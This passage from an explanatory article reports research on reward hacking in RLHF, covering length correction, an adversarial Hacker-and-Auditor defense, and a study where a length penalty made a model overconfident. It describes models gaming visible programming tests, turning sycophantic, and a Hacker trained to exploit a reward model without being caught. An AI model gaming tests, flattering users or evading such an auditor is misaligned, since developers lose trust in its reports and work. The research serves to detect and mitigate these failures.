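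Length correction addresses only one bias, the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every extra word or token. A method called ODIN instead trains the reward model to produce two scores, one that captures the effect of length and one that should reflect quality apart from length. It then uses only the second score to train the language model.

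Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's newest outputs. Once people have compared answers that contain the bait with better ones that don't, the reward model should stop rewarding it. This is how Christiano and colleagues kept their policies from exploiting the reward model. The method requires new human judgments in every round, and it can't correct for a preference that the human judges share.

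### An attacker and an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares these defenses with a new two-stage method that looks for exploitation during training.

In the first stage, two models are trained against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is trained to get high scores without being caught, and the Auditor is trained to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity just before the final score, rather than the answers directly. This activity contains much more information than the score.

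The Auditor learns from examples of good answers and exploits. The good answers are the ones people preferred in the original data. A Hacker answer counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer but differs from the rejected one in an unusual way, judging by the reward model's internal activity. The researchers keep updating the Auditor as the Hacker changes its methods, and they store old exploits so that the Auditor can still detect them.

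In the second stage they train an ordinary policy, but multiply its reward by the Auditor's confidence:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the Auditor's doubt lowers the reward. The Auditor gave genuine high-scoring answers 0.89 on average and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a 10-point answer would keep 7.9 points at the genuine average and 0.4 at the exploit average. The reward model alone could hardly distinguish the two groups, scoring genuine answers at 0.91 and exploits at 0.89.

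The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of three small open models tested. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. Gaming is how often it cheated on visible programming tests, and the last column is how often its programs passed hidden tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
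| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RLHF, no defense | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Length correction (ODIN) | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Every defense reduced exploitation, but the older ones also reduced helpfulness considerably, while the Auditor hardly reduced it at all. The most useful comparison is with the retrained reward model, because the researchers retrained it on the Hacker's own answers. Both defenses had access to the same exploits, so the Auditor's advantage must come from how it used them.

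The researchers also checked whether the Auditor had merely learned the rule they used to select exploits. They built a test in which genuine answers looked suspicious by that rule and exploits looked normal. The chance that the Auditor ranked a genuine answer above an exploit fell only from 82% to 79%.

Exploitation spread from one kind of task to another. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests also became more sycophantic, rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its training had not rewarded sycophancy. The defense transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was nearly as good at detecting excessive length, but Auditors did much worse when they moved between programming and the other two tasks.

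The method needs access to the reward model's internal activity and a second round of adversarial training, and a high $\gamma$ starts to suppress good answers too. A more basic worry is that the Auditor becomes part of the proxy once its confidence is part of the reward, so a policy can raise its reward by finding answers that the Auditor misjudges. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a dedicated Hacker should withstand an ordinary policy. Their results support this for three known kinds of exploitation in small models, but longer training of a much more capable policy would be a harder test.

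### When removing one bias feeds another

Correcting a known bias can also go wrong in a way that the usual tests miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small open model, with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
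|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model also became more confident while getting far more open-ended questions wrong. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, which means the penalty caused both changes.

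The toy evaluator had the same problem. When it gave less weight to its first taste, catering to a second became the best use of the author's time. In the real case, the first taste was length and the second was apparently confidence. This case is messier because the two are connected. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from brevity itself, since a shorter answer leaves less room for reasoning.

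Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't tell whether training with a corrected reward model will improve a policy by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof uses one corrected reward model and four starting policies, and the test results are identical in all four cases. Yet training improves one policy cleanly, improves another while strengthening a different bias, makes the third worse by shifting it to a different bias, and makes the fourth worse without any shift. The outcomes differ because of answers that the policies produce only after training, which the fixed set doesn't contain.

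A fixed test can overstate how well a defense works, as one published correction for length bias shows. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on a common set of prompts. But a policy learns from comparing answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On a set of school math problems, all five corrected models favored longer answers, and for one of them the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

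The remedy is to optimize a policy against the corrected reward model, then measure both the quality of its answers and its other biases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to distinguish the outcomes if the developer measures the right biases. They reviewed 30 published studies of corrections and found none that had done it fully. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others showed that quality rose after optimization but did not track other biases, and the remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimization.

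Penalizing one bias doesn't always make another worse. Sycophancy did not clearly change in the length penalty experiment, and in Beigi's comparison ODIN reduced sycophancy and gaming as well as length. The Auditor also reduced exploitation on tasks it had not been trained on. But the main results for ODIN and the Auditor cover sycophancy, length and programming tests, not overconfidence, which Lamparth and colleagues found had worsened.
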